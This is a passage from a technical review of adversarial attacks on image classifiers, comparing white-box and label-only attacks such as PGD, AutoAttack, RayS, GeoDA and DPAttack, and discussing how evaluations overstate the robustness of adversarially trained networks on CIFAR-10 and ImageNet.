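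More computation doesn't make up for the wrong loss either. Ma and colleagues ran 400-step PGD from 100 starting points, or 40,000 gradient steps per image, which matches the number of label queries RayS was allowed. On 1,000 test images, accuracy after PGD was still 56.0% for Sensible Adversarial Training, 64.1% for Feature Scattering and 70.7% for Adversarial Interpolation. RayS reduced accuracy to between 42.5% and 46.9%.

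Croce and Hein's results allow a test of whether distance is the better guide, because one of their white-box attacks, FAB, uses gradients to minimise distance. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while the targeted versions try each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The last column is for the original network from Mądry's group.

| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Sensible Adversarial Training | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation | Mądry network |
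|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD variant, cross-entropy | 56.6% | 64.4% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| PGD variant, ratio loss, untargeted | 48.4% | 49.0% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| FAB, untargeted | 38.9% | 40.8% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| PGD variant, ratio loss, targeted | 35.9% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 35.4% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| AutoAttack | 34.2% | 36.6% | 36.5% | 44.0% |

Among the untargeted attacks, minimising distance beats the ratio loss by 8 to 10 points on the three defences and by less than a point on the ordinary network, which supports Chen and Gu. But the targeted ratio loss is a surrogate too, and it does slightly better than FAB on two of the three defences, so a well-chosen loss can also find these adversarial examples. Minimising distance is not enough by itself, since Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both minimise distance but left at least 66% accuracy on each defence.

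Step size also matters. Croce and Hein ran ordinary cross-entropy PGD with steps of 2ε, long enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with steps of ε/4 on the three defences, but 1.6 points higher on the Mądry network. They suggest that PGD with long steps behaves like an informed random search, which helps when the local slope is misleading. RayS never follows a local slope. It also starts with changes larger than ε and shrinks them, as FAB does, and Ma and colleagues found that FAB's first few steps outside the limit reduced the imbalance between the two terms. These features, along with the distance criterion, probably contribute to RayS's success.

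Small differences in how researchers run an attack also have large effects here. Under attacks using the margin loss, Feature Scattering's accuracy was 54.8% in Chen and Gu's experiment, 60.6% in Zhang and Wang's and 69.6% in Ma and colleagues'.

### AutoAttack goes lower still

AutoAttack confirms the warning from RayS and lowers the accuracy of all three networks further:

| | Sensible Adversarial Training | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
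|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 60.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| RayS | 42.5% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| AutoAttack | 34.2% | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| Overstatement by PGD | 25.9 points | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| Overstatement by RayS | 8.3 | 7.9 | 10.5 |

RayS overstates robustness somewhat more here than on the eleven other adversarially trained networks, where it did so by 4.0 to 6.9 points. About a point of the overstatement may come from the choice of images, because clean accuracy was slightly higher on Chen and Gu's 1,000 images than on the full test set. The three defences' accuracy was 33.8%, 36.3% and 36.6% under Ma and colleagues' strongest combination of attacks, almost the same as under AutoAttack, so the true values are probably not much lower.

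RayS is more reliable for comparing networks. The Adversarial Interpolation paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy, about 22 points more than Mądry's group had reported for its network. Under RayS, Adversarial Interpolation scores 3.8 points lower than that network, and under AutoAttack it scores 7.6 points lower. All three defences are still far more robust than a standard network, which AutoAttack reduces to 0% accuracy.

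### How many queries does the warning need?

Accuracy under RayS settles after about 10,000 iterations, but it only has to fall below the white-box figure to serve as a warning. On the original Mądry network, RayS had reached about four fifths of its final success rate by 4,000 queries. If it progressed at the same pace on the three defences, 4,000 queries would reduce accuracy to roughly 53% on Sensible Adversarial Training, 54% on Feature Scattering and 56% on Adversarial Interpolation. These estimates are all well below the PGD figures. Two are also clearly below the CW figures, but the Feature Scattering estimate is too close to the CW figure of 54.8% to tell which is lower. The estimates are rough because the pace comes from a different network and a sample of 100 images.

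A weaker label-only attack may not reveal the problem even with 40,000 queries. HopSkipJump reduced accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation to 70.5%, below the 75.3% under PGD, so anyone who had run only PGD would have noticed a problem. Anyone who had also run CW, which reduced accuracy to 68.9%, would not have. On Feature Scattering, accuracy under HopSkipJump was just 0.4 points lower than under PGD. On Sensible Adversarial Training it was 6.5 points higher, so HopSkipJump revealed no problem there. Sign-OPT revealed no problem with any of the three defences.

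However, comparing networks with each other reveals more. These are Chen and Gu's average boundary distances:

| Network | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Sign-OPT distance | HopSkipJump distance | RayS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 50.6% | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1% | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
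| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 0.169 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Every hard-label attack, even Sign-OPT, found errors closer to the original images on the three defences than on the first two networks, reversing the ranking under PGD. This doesn't prove that the three defences are weaker, because an attack can work less well on one network than on another. HopSkipJump's accuracies, for example, wrongly rank the PGD-trained network above TRADES. But such a consistent reversal is a good reason to look for a better white-box attack. The comparison needs more than a few hundred queries, since HopSkipJump's distances still made Feature Scattering look more robust after 300 queries in the Tangent Attack experiments.

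### What the check can prove

If a hard-label attack leaves lower accuracy than a white-box attack on the same images at the same ε, the white-box figure is too high. The white-box figure can still be too high when the hard-label attack leaves higher accuracy. For Sensible Adversarial Training, HopSkipJump leaves 66.6% accuracy and PGD leaves 60.1%, but AutoAttack reduces it to 34.2%.

Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive than comparing totals. A hard-label attack can fool the classifier on fewer images overall and still succeed on some that the white-box attack missed. Each of those images lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy.

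Croce and colleagues cite earlier guidance that a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is a sign of overstated robustness, and they describe an example from their own leaderboard. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the network's scores jump abruptly as the image changes. Among the white-box attacks, FAB found no adversarial examples and the better PGD variant left 32.3% accuracy. Square Attack, which is black-box, left 20.4%. Because of this gap, they ran Square Attack from 30 starting points, which reduced the accuracy to 7.4%.

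The three defences in the RayS paper, however, passed several black-box checks. Zhang and Wang tested Feature Scattering with adversarial images made on other networks, and it kept about 80% accuracy or more. They concluded that their training had not merely masked the gradients. Ma and colleagues tested all three defences with adversarial images made on standard networks, and this attack broke only about 1% of the test images. They also sampled 100,000 random points within ε of each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed to break, and none was adversarial. Finally, they ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from class scores, with about 800,000 queries per image, and it did slightly worse than PGD.

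SPSA probably failed because it used the same kind of misleading loss. Its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points when Ma and colleagues replaced that loss with their two-stage one. A black-box attack is a useful check only if it doesn't share the white-box attack's weakness. RayS meets that condition because it uses no surrogate loss.

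## An ImageNet experiment on how much distance adversarial training adds

The RayS experiments use small CIFAR-10 images and mostly compare accuracies. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) compared boundary distances on ImageNet photographs. They asked whether adversarial training adds as much distance against an attacker who sees only labels as against one with gradients.

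The experiment compared two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. It used 300 images that both networks classify correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't affect the comparison. The hard-label attacks were Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the newer GeoDA. The robustness gain is the ratio of the two networks' boundary distances, measured in ℓ2.

DeepFool, a white-box attack, found distances of 0.209 on the standard network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, about a 17-fold gain. The hard-label attacks generally gave smaller gains, which rose as the attacks made more queries. Rahmati and colleagues plot these gains as curves and don't give exact values. They conclude that adversarial training helps less against attackers who know less about the network.

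At any given budget, each attack still needed a larger change to fool the adversarially trained network than the standard one. Attackers without gradients end up further from the boundary on both networks, but the gain from adversarial training shrinks because their distances grow by a larger factor on the standard network.

### Is the white-box gain really 17?

*DeepFool* (2015) finds small changes by treating the network as linear. For two classes, let f be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Each step moves the image to where the linear approximation of f reaches zero:

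$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

If f were linear, DeepFool would reach the nearest point of the boundary in one step. Real networks need several, and the attack stops once the class changes. In the experiment by Rahmati and colleagues, DeepFool took a median of 4 steps on the standard network and 2 on the adversarially trained one, with maximums of 15 and 4. So the adversarially trained network behaves more like a linear function, at least along DeepFool's path.

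The two distances come from 1,000 images, while the hard-label attacks used 300. The step counts in the table are labeled as medians, but the distances have no label showing whether they are medians or means.

Their absolute size is also uncertain. *GeoDA*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), gives a median of 0.026 for DeepFool on a standard ResNet-50, an eighth of the later figure. Different pixel scales may explain the gap. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) complain in *RoBIC* that most papers measure distances after preprocessing, when pixel values may run from 0 to 1 for one network and from −3 to 3 for another. The ratio of two networks' distances doesn't depend on the scale, provided both networks use the same one.

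DeepFool's own weakness matters more. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, show that it often stops some way past the boundary, and that its change is often far from perpendicular to the boundary, as the shortest change would be. Their attack adds a step that turns the change towards the perpendicular. These are their median ℓ2 distances on ImageNet, again for ResNet-50 networks:

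| White-box attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 |

This experiment evidently used a different adversarially trained network, with a much closer boundary, so its gain of 8.9 can't replace the 17 from the 2021 experiment. DeepFool overstated the standard network's distance by a factor of 3.4 and the adversarially trained network's by only 1.7, which halved the gain. If DeepFool erred in the same proportions in the 2021 experiment, the white-box gain there would be about 35, and the gap between white-box and hard-label gains would probably be wider than Rahmati and colleagues report.

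### The same pattern with another attack

Maho and colleagues measured both kinds of distance on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each network, they estimated the size of the change that halves its accuracy, which is roughly the median distance over correctly classified images. For the hard-label attack, they used SurFree with 5,000 queries. SurFree picks random directions and searches along an arc in each, without estimating the boundary's orientation.

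The table converts their figures to ℓ2 distances with pixel values between 0 and 1. Torchvision and timm are software libraries that distribute trained networks.

| ResNet-50 | White-box | SurFree | SurFree ÷ white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from torchvision | 0.15 | 4.2 | 28 |
| Standard, from timm | 0.23 | 6.6 | 29 |
| Adversarially trained | 3.9 | 15.0 | 3.9 |

The gain is 26 with gradients and 3.6 with labels when measured against the torchvision network, and 17 and 2.3 when measured against the timm network. Rahmati and colleagues' main finding holds with a different attack and a better white-box reference. The gain also depends considerably on the choice of standard network, since the two used here share an architecture but their white-box distances differ by half.

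More queries might not have closed the gap. On EfficientNet, a standard network of another type, SurFree had stopped improving by 3,000 queries, when its distance was still about 21 times the white-box distance.

Maho and colleagues give two contradictory explanations. In their discussion, they suggest that white-box distance shows how close images lie to the class borders and hard-label distance shows how complicated those borders are. In their conclusion, they swap what the two distances show.

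### How GeoDA works

The shortest way from a point to a flat surface is along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. If a decision boundary were flat, an attacker could estimate its normal anywhere on it, however far from the original image, and then follow that direction from the original. GeoDA does this in three steps:

1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the original and a misclassified image.
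2. Add random noise to that point many times, submit each result, and estimate the normal from the answers much as HopSkipJump does.
3. Go back to the original image and move along the estimated normal until the class changes. The crossing is the next boundary point.

Real boundaries are curved, so GeoDA repeats the last two steps. HopSkipJump moves along its estimate from the current boundary point instead of from the original image, so its new direction combines the old one with the estimate.

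Rahmati and colleagues prove in the GeoDA paper that, with unlimited queries, the attack converges to the nearest boundary point if the boundary's curvature times the distance to it is less than 1. Curvature is one over the radius of the ball that fits the boundary. With limited queries, they split the error into a part due to curvature, which shrinks by a factor λ in each round, and a part due to noisy estimates, which falls with the square root of the number of queries per round. Noise does less harm in early rounds, when there is still a lot of distance to gain, so the best plan multiplies the number of queries by λ^(−2/3) from one round to the next. They choose λ = 0.6, which gives each round 1.4 times as many queries as the last. With 1,000 queries, the attack runs for six rounds and uses about a third of the queries in the final one.

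They tested the attack on 350 images with a standard ResNet-50. These are median ℓ2 distances:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.9 | 24.7 | 5.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| GeoDA | 11.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency noise only | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The last row restricts the noise to smooth patterns that vary slowly across the image, which leaves far fewer dimensions to search.

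In the 2021 experiment, GeoDA and HopSkipJump found almost the same distances on the standard network, but GeoDA found much smaller distances than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained one. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the decision boundary, because GeoDA explicitly assumes that the boundary is nearly flat.

Low-frequency noise could produce the same split. On CIFAR-10, Garcia and colleagues found that restricting HopSkipJump to a coarse grid raised its success rate on an adversarially trained network and lowered it on a standard one. The paper doesn't specify which version of GeoDA it used. If GeoDA searched only smooth patterns and HopSkipJump had no such restriction, GeoDA could outperform HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained network even if both networks' boundaries were equally flat.

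### The argument from flat boundaries

Rahmati and colleagues explain the smaller hard-label gain as follows:

- Adversarial training flattens the decision boundary as well as moving it away from the images.
- On a flatter boundary, the same number of label queries gives a better estimate of the normal.
- An attacker who has to estimate the normal therefore loses less accuracy on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one. An attacker with gradients has no such estimate to improve.

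They cite earlier studies to support the claim about training. They call the claim about estimates intuitive and don't test it, although anyone with the network's weights could easily do so. *CGBA* (2023), which presents another hard-label attack, also attributes poor normal estimates to small budgets and curved boundaries.

Curvature can hurt a hard-label attack in two ways, and the argument depends on at least one of them. First, it can make the estimate of the normal at the current boundary point less accurate. The proof by Chen and colleagues for HopSkipJump implies that this effect should be small when the probes are short, because any smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. Second, curvature can make even a correct estimate less useful, since the normal at a distant boundary point may not point towards the nearest one, as Rahmati and colleagues also mention. This second problem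 doesn't arise on a flat boundary, where the normals at all points are parallel.

### How much flatter is the boundary?

The study they rely on most is *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool images for 20 more passes through the data. In slices plotted along the normal and a random direction, the boundary was visibly flatter after this training. The curvature of the loss around test images also fell sharply.

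Flatness makes simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% after one gradient step and 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. With the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% after one step and 56.9% after 20.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks by penalizing the curvature of the loss, without using adversarial images. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, one such network had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for an adversarially trained network of the same design and 0.0% for a standard one. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes that flatness is a general property of more robust networks.

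In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the boundary itself, rather than the loss, on CIFAR-10. They used the second derivatives of the difference between two class scores at boundary points near 50 test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and affected its curvature far more than the choice of architecture did.

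Two of the findings weaken the case that adversarial training hinders hard-label attacks. The difference between the networks was smaller in random directions, which these attacks probe, than in the directions where the boundary is closest. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary more near the images than far from them, where an attack with few queries spends most of its queries.

GeoDA's proof depends on curvature multiplied by distance, and adversarial training lowers curvature but raises distance, so its effect on the product is unclear. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give enough CIFAR-10 figures for a rough estimate of the product. Their curvature measure is the largest second derivative of the network's output at the image, divided by the length of its gradient. The distances are medians found by the SuperDeepFool attack. The last two rows are for networks trained on attack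 images, one using DDN and the other SuperDeepFool.

| Network | Curvature | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74 | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| Trained on DDN images | 4.3 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| Trained on SuperDeepFool images | 1.7 | 1.01 | 1.7 |

Curvature falls by a factor of 17 in one case and 45 in the other, but the product of curvature and distance falls only by a factor of two to four. The adversarially trained boundaries are therefore flatter relative to the distance an attack has to cover, but not dramatically. These figures describe the worst direction at the image, not a typical direction at the boundary, so the advantage for random probes could be quite different.

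Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature on ImageNet from labels alone by fitting circles through successive boundary points. The measure is already scaled by the attack's current distance. For targeted attacks at ℓ2 distances of 30 to 40, it is about 26 on a standard ResNet-50 and between 1.2 and 2.2 on three adversarially trained ones. These values assume that Sun's logarithms are natural.

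That is a large difference, but the attacks in the 2021 experiment are untargeted, meaning they accept any wrong class. For untargeted attacks at the same distances, Sun's estimate for the standard network is only 0.4. The standard boundary is therefore already fairly flat, which leaves much less for adversarial training to improve. Sun gives no untargeted estimates for adversarially trained networks, and warns against using curvature to predict how fast an attack converges.

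### A calculation for perfectly flat boundaries

None of these papers calculates the gain that a flat boundary would imply. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, an attacker who moves in a direction whose angle to the normal has cosine c reaches it at distance r/c. If the direction comes from B random probes in d dimensions, c is about 1/√(1 + πd/2B), as for HopSkipJump.

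With 1,000 probes, c is 0.41 on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 0.065 on ImageNet (d = 150,528). The formula that Ma and colleagues proved for perpendicular probes in Sign-OPT gives 0.46 and 0.065, so the approximation is good when B is small compared with d.

The formula for c doesn't include the distance r, so if both boundaries are flat, the attacker's distance grows by the same factor, 1/c, on both networks, and the gain stays at 17 whatever the query budget.

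The next table shows the formula's results for the two DeepFool distances, assuming that all the queries go into a single estimate. It also repeats GeoDA's measured medians on a standard ResNet-50 from the 2020 paper.

| Queries | Cosine | Standard, calculated | Standard, measured | Adversarially trained, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 56 |
| 5,000 | 0.144 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 25 |
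| 20,000 | 0.279 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 13 |

So a gain below 17 requires some difference between the networks that this calculation leaves out. One candidate, proposed in the paper, is a better estimate on the adversarially trained network. To halve the gain, the estimate's cosine there would have to be twice that on the standard network, for example 0.065 against 0.033. These cosines correspond to angles of 86.3 and 88.1 degrees, so when estimates are this poor, a difference of about two degrees doubles the distance.

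The measured column gives the authors some support. GeoDA's distance on the standard network fell from 3.7 times the flat-boundary figure at 1,000 queries to 1.4 times at 20,000. Something besides the number of probes therefore limited the attack at small budgets, and curvature is a plausible cause. Part of the shortfall arises because GeoDA splits its queries over several rounds. The two papers may use different pixel scales, so the exact multiples are unreliable, though the trend still holds.

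The other possible explanation is the starting image. An attack can always return its starting image, which limits how far away its result can be, and this limit matters more on the network with the more distant boundary. Boundary Attack makes little progress in 1,000 queries on ImageNet, and its median of 47.9 suggests that attacks begin at a distance of about 50. The calculated distance for the adversarially trained network at 1,000 queries is 56, so an attacker there would do no better than the starting image, while the same attacker on the standard network would have moved much closer. With no queries, the gain is the ratio of the two starting distances, which has little to do with how the networks were trained to resist small changes. As the query budget grows, the limit stops mattering and the gain rises towards the white-box value.

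Both explanations predict a gain that rises with queries, so the curves in the 2021 paper can't decide between them.

A flat boundary also doesn't obviously favour GeoDA over HopSkipJump. On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump's steps amount to an equally weighted average of its starting direction and all its estimates so far. With 1,000 queries on ImageNet, this average has a cosine of about 0.054. GeoDA's last round alone gives 0.037, and pooling all its queries would give at most 0.065. The two attacks should therefore perform about equally well, but GeoDA did much better on the adversarially trained network.

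### What would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from measuring the cosine between the estimated normal and two other directions, the exact normal and the direction to a near-optimal adversarial example. A researcher with the network's weights can compute the exact normal at any boundary point and find such an example with a white-box attack. Measuring these cosines on both networks, with equal numbers of probes, would show whether label-only attackers get better directions on the adversarially trained network. If the cosines were equal across the two networks, flatness could not explain the smaller gain.

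Researchers could test the effect of the starting image by beginning every attack at the same multiple of each network's white-box distance, such as ten times. If the gain from adversarial training were still smaller than the white-box gain, the search would have to be the cause. Even without this test, reporting the distance at query zero would help.

The RoBIC figures allow a partial test. SurFree's distance of 15.0 on the adversarially trained network is far below 50, so the starting image was probably not what limited it. If the white-box distance of 3.9 is about right and the boundary is flat, SurFree's final direction had a cosine of about 0.26. That is surprisingly high for an attack with 5,000 queries in total, since learning the exact slope along 5,000 random directions would typically give a cosine of only √(5,000/150,528), or 0.18. On the standard torchvision network, SurFree's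 cosine works out to 0.04.

A flat boundary can't raise a random search in the full space above that 0.18. A search in fewer dimensions can exceed it, and Ma and colleagues describe SurFree as looking for changes among low-frequency patterns. Most likely, smooth changes are unusually effective against this adversarially trained network, which would lower the hard-label gain whether or not the boundary is flat. Running GeoDA on both networks with and without the low-frequency restriction would test this directly.

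## A 2026 test of standard and adversarially trained networks at 1,000 queries

Most of the experiments so far allowed several thousand queries per image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, tests adversarially trained networks with only 1,000, and standard networks with as few as five. It introduces DPAttack and compares it with HopSkipJump, RayS and several newer attacks, mostly in the ℓ∞ norm. The strongest of these newer attacks is ADBA, a faster version of the RayS search.

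### How ADBA compares two directions

When a sign flip helps, RayS runs a binary search to measure the new boundary distance, which takes about ten queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues argue in *ADBA* (2025) that most of this precision is unnecessary, because every direction is poor early in the attack and the attack only has to determine which of two is better.

ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two new directions, then submits the image moved by the current best distance along each. If the network classifies both images correctly, ADBA keeps its old direction. If only one is misclassified, ADBA adopts that direction, and the tested distance becomes the new best. If both are misclassified, ADBA halves the distance and tries again, narrowing the range until exactly one is misclassified.

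For example, suppose the best distance so far is 0.20 and both new directions cause errors there. At 0.10, neither does. At 0.15, only the second does, so ADBA keeps it and continues from 0.15. This takes six queries. The boundary in that direction is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and ADBA doesn't locate it more precisely.

The expected cost is easy to calculate. Let a be the probability that a random direction's boundary lies within the tested distance. If the two directions are independent, a test separates them with probability

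$$P(\text{separated}) = 2a(1-a)$$

The chance that a single test chooses a winner is largest, at one half, when the tested distance is the median boundary distance. Choosing a winner then takes an average of two tests of two queries each, or four queries. A variant called ADBA-md estimates the median from a fitted distribution instead of using the midpoint of the range. On six standard ImageNet networks, it used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain ADBA. The average can be below four because a comparison ends after two queries if both directions fail the first test.

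Unlike RayS, ADBA can replace a direction with a worse one, because the distance it records for the old direction is only an upper bound. Wang and colleagues found that checking for this mistake doubled the number of queries and gained very little.

### How DPAttack chooses its starting direction

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening every colour value equally. DPAttack starts with noise that has the same mix of frequencies as the image under attack. It cuts the image into small squares, for example 8 × 8 pixels, and uses the discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG compression, to split each square into coarse and fine patterns. For each frequency f, it measures the standard deviation σ of that pattern's strength across the squares. It then adds random noise of the same size and converts the result back to pixels:

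$$\Delta_f \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_f^2), \qquad d_0 = \mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathrm{IDCT}(I+\Delta)-x\big)$$

Here x is the image, I is its frequency representation, and IDCT is the inverse transform. d₀ keeps only the signs of the change, so it is a RayS-style direction. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so d₀ consists of patches in which neighbouring values have the same sign.

Generating this direction takes no queries. On a standard ResNet-50, its median boundary distance was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for the RayS start. Earlier hard-label attacks had also used smooth patterns. Shukla and colleagues, for example, had described a change to a whole ImageNet photograph with 972 numbers. DPAttack's contribution is to take the mix of frequencies from the image itself.

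Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images, but their evidence is mixed. In the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a standard vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, but only 0.03 for the standard ResNet-50. In the two colour channels, the ResNet-50's correlations were above 0.9, while the WideResNet-50's were negative.

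DPAttack then searches much as ADBA does, except that it treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit and flips whole groups of runs. With 8 × 8 squares, this reduces the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image to about 11,000 units. The dynamic version also tries several square sizes on each image, which takes about 15 queries on standard networks and 25 on adversarially trained ones. A fixed version uses whichever size had the highest average success rate across budgets, which makes its results slightly optimistic.

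The paper's theory predicts a large advantage for this search. Isolating one coherent block of the gradient should take 16 or 17 steps with fixed cuts and about one with runs. The measured advantage is much smaller. With a limit of 1,000 queries on the ResNet-50, successful attacks averaged 131 queries with dynamic DPAttack and 163 with ADBA. One of the proofs also has a gap, because it assumes that the gains from flipping two adjacent runs partly cancel when the runs have opposite signs. But if the gradient changes sign where the runs meet, they are either both right or both wrong, and when both are wrong, flipping them together gains more than flipping either alone.

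### The standard ResNet-50

The success rates below are for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which is about three times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
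| DPAttack, dynamic | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The choice among the last three attacks hardly matters at 5,000 queries but matters a great deal at 100, where the same undefended network keeps 75% of its correct answers under RayS and 34% under DPAttack. The fixed version of DPAttack succeeded on 37% of images with only ten queries, so the starting direction accounts for much of its success.

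Each figure comes from 200 images, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points. The networks must have classified these images correctly before the attacks, because some attacks succeeded on none of them at the smallest budgets. Different budgets also seem to use different images, because RayS's success rate on another standard network fell from 96.5% at 30,000 queries to 95.5% at 40,000, even though RayS makes no random choices and extra queries can't undo a success. Small changes along a row therefore mean little.

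### The adversarially trained networks

The adversarially trained ImageNet network is a WideResNet-50, which is as deep as the ResNet-50 but has wider layers. It was trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.031, but Liu and colleagues attacked it with a larger limit of 0.05. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet from RobustBench, but the paper gives neither its exact name nor the ε used to attack it. The standard CIFAR-10 tests used an ε of 0.05.

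These are the success rates at 1,000 queries:

| Attack | ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 4.5% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 20.0% |
| DPAttack, dynamic | 97.5% | 48.5% | 97.0% | 21.0% |

The newer attacks gain very little on the adversarially trained networks. DPAttack beats ADBA by seven images out of 200 on ImageNet, which is within sampling error, and it beats RayS by one image on CIFAR-10. In the six years since RayS, new attacks have mostly reduced the number of queries needed to attack standard networks.

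The paper gives no AutoAttack accuracy for either network, and the CIFAR-10 figure can't be looked up because RobustBench lists many WideResNets. The full amount by which these attacks overstate robustness is therefore unknown. On ImageNet, RayS overstates it by at least 6 points, since the fixed version of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images.

The choice of ε matters more than the choice among the last three attacks. These are the success rates on the adversarially trained ImageNet network at four limits:

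| ε | ADBA | DPAttack, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Near the limit used in training, ADBA succeeds on about a quarter of the images, compared with almost half at 0.05. Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance of about 0.055. Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 0.057 for HopSkipJump on a *standard* ResNet-50 with the same number of queries. So replacing an old attack with a better one can change the measured distance as much as adversarial training does.

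The starting direction has a large effect on attack success against the adversarially trained network. Liu and colleagues ran ADBA's search from several starting directions with a budget of 500 queries. It succeeded on 45.0% of images when it started with uniform brightening and 16.5% when it started with Gaussian noise. On a standard vision transformer, the rates were 75.5% and 52.5%. Uniform brightening is the smoothest possible change, so this fits earlier evidence from SurFree that smooth changes work unusually well on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. With ADBA's search, DPAttack's starting procedure succeeded on 37.0% of images, fewer than uniform brightening did. It reached 50.5% only with DPAttack's own search.

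### The difference grows with the budget

On ImageNet at 1,000 queries, the success rates on the standard and adversarially trained networks differ by 10 percentage points under HopSkipJump, 45 under RayS, and about 49 under ADBA and DPAttack. The standard error of each difference is about 4 points or less, so the differences under RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are roughly the same, and the difference under HopSkipJump is much smaller.

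The difference also depends on the query budget. It is zero before the first query, because no attack has succeeded yet, and it grows while the attack breaks new images faster on the standard network. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every image there, any further successes on the adversarially trained network reduce the difference.

For the adversarially trained network, the paper gives no rates for smaller budgets in its main comparison, but its median query counts supply one more point per attack. RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images, and half of those successes came within 91 queries, so its success rate at 91 queries was about 22%. The standard network's rates at these budgets are interpolated from the paper's table:

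| Attack | Queries | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 91 | about 23% | about 22% | 1 point |
| RayS | 1,000 | 89.5% | 44.5% | 45 |
| ADBA | 58 | about 27% | about 23% | 4 |
| ADBA | 1,000 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 48.5 |
| DPAttack, dynamic | 90 | about 65% | about 24% | 41 |
| DPAttack, dynamic | 1,000 | 97.5% | 48.5% | 49 |

An evaluator who stopped RayS after 91 queries would conclude that adversarial training had achieved nothing. After about the same number of queries, DPAttack already shows most of the final difference between the standard and adversarially trained networks. This is because it breaks the standard network much sooner than RayS does, although it is no better than RayS on the adversarially trained network at that point.

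Comparing median query counts would be even more misleading, because the median covers only successful attacks. RayS needed a median of 91 queries per success on the adversarially trained network and 226 on the standard one, which makes the adversarially trained network look easier to attack. But the attacks that succeeded on that network were on the easy images, while those on harder images used the whole query budget and failed.

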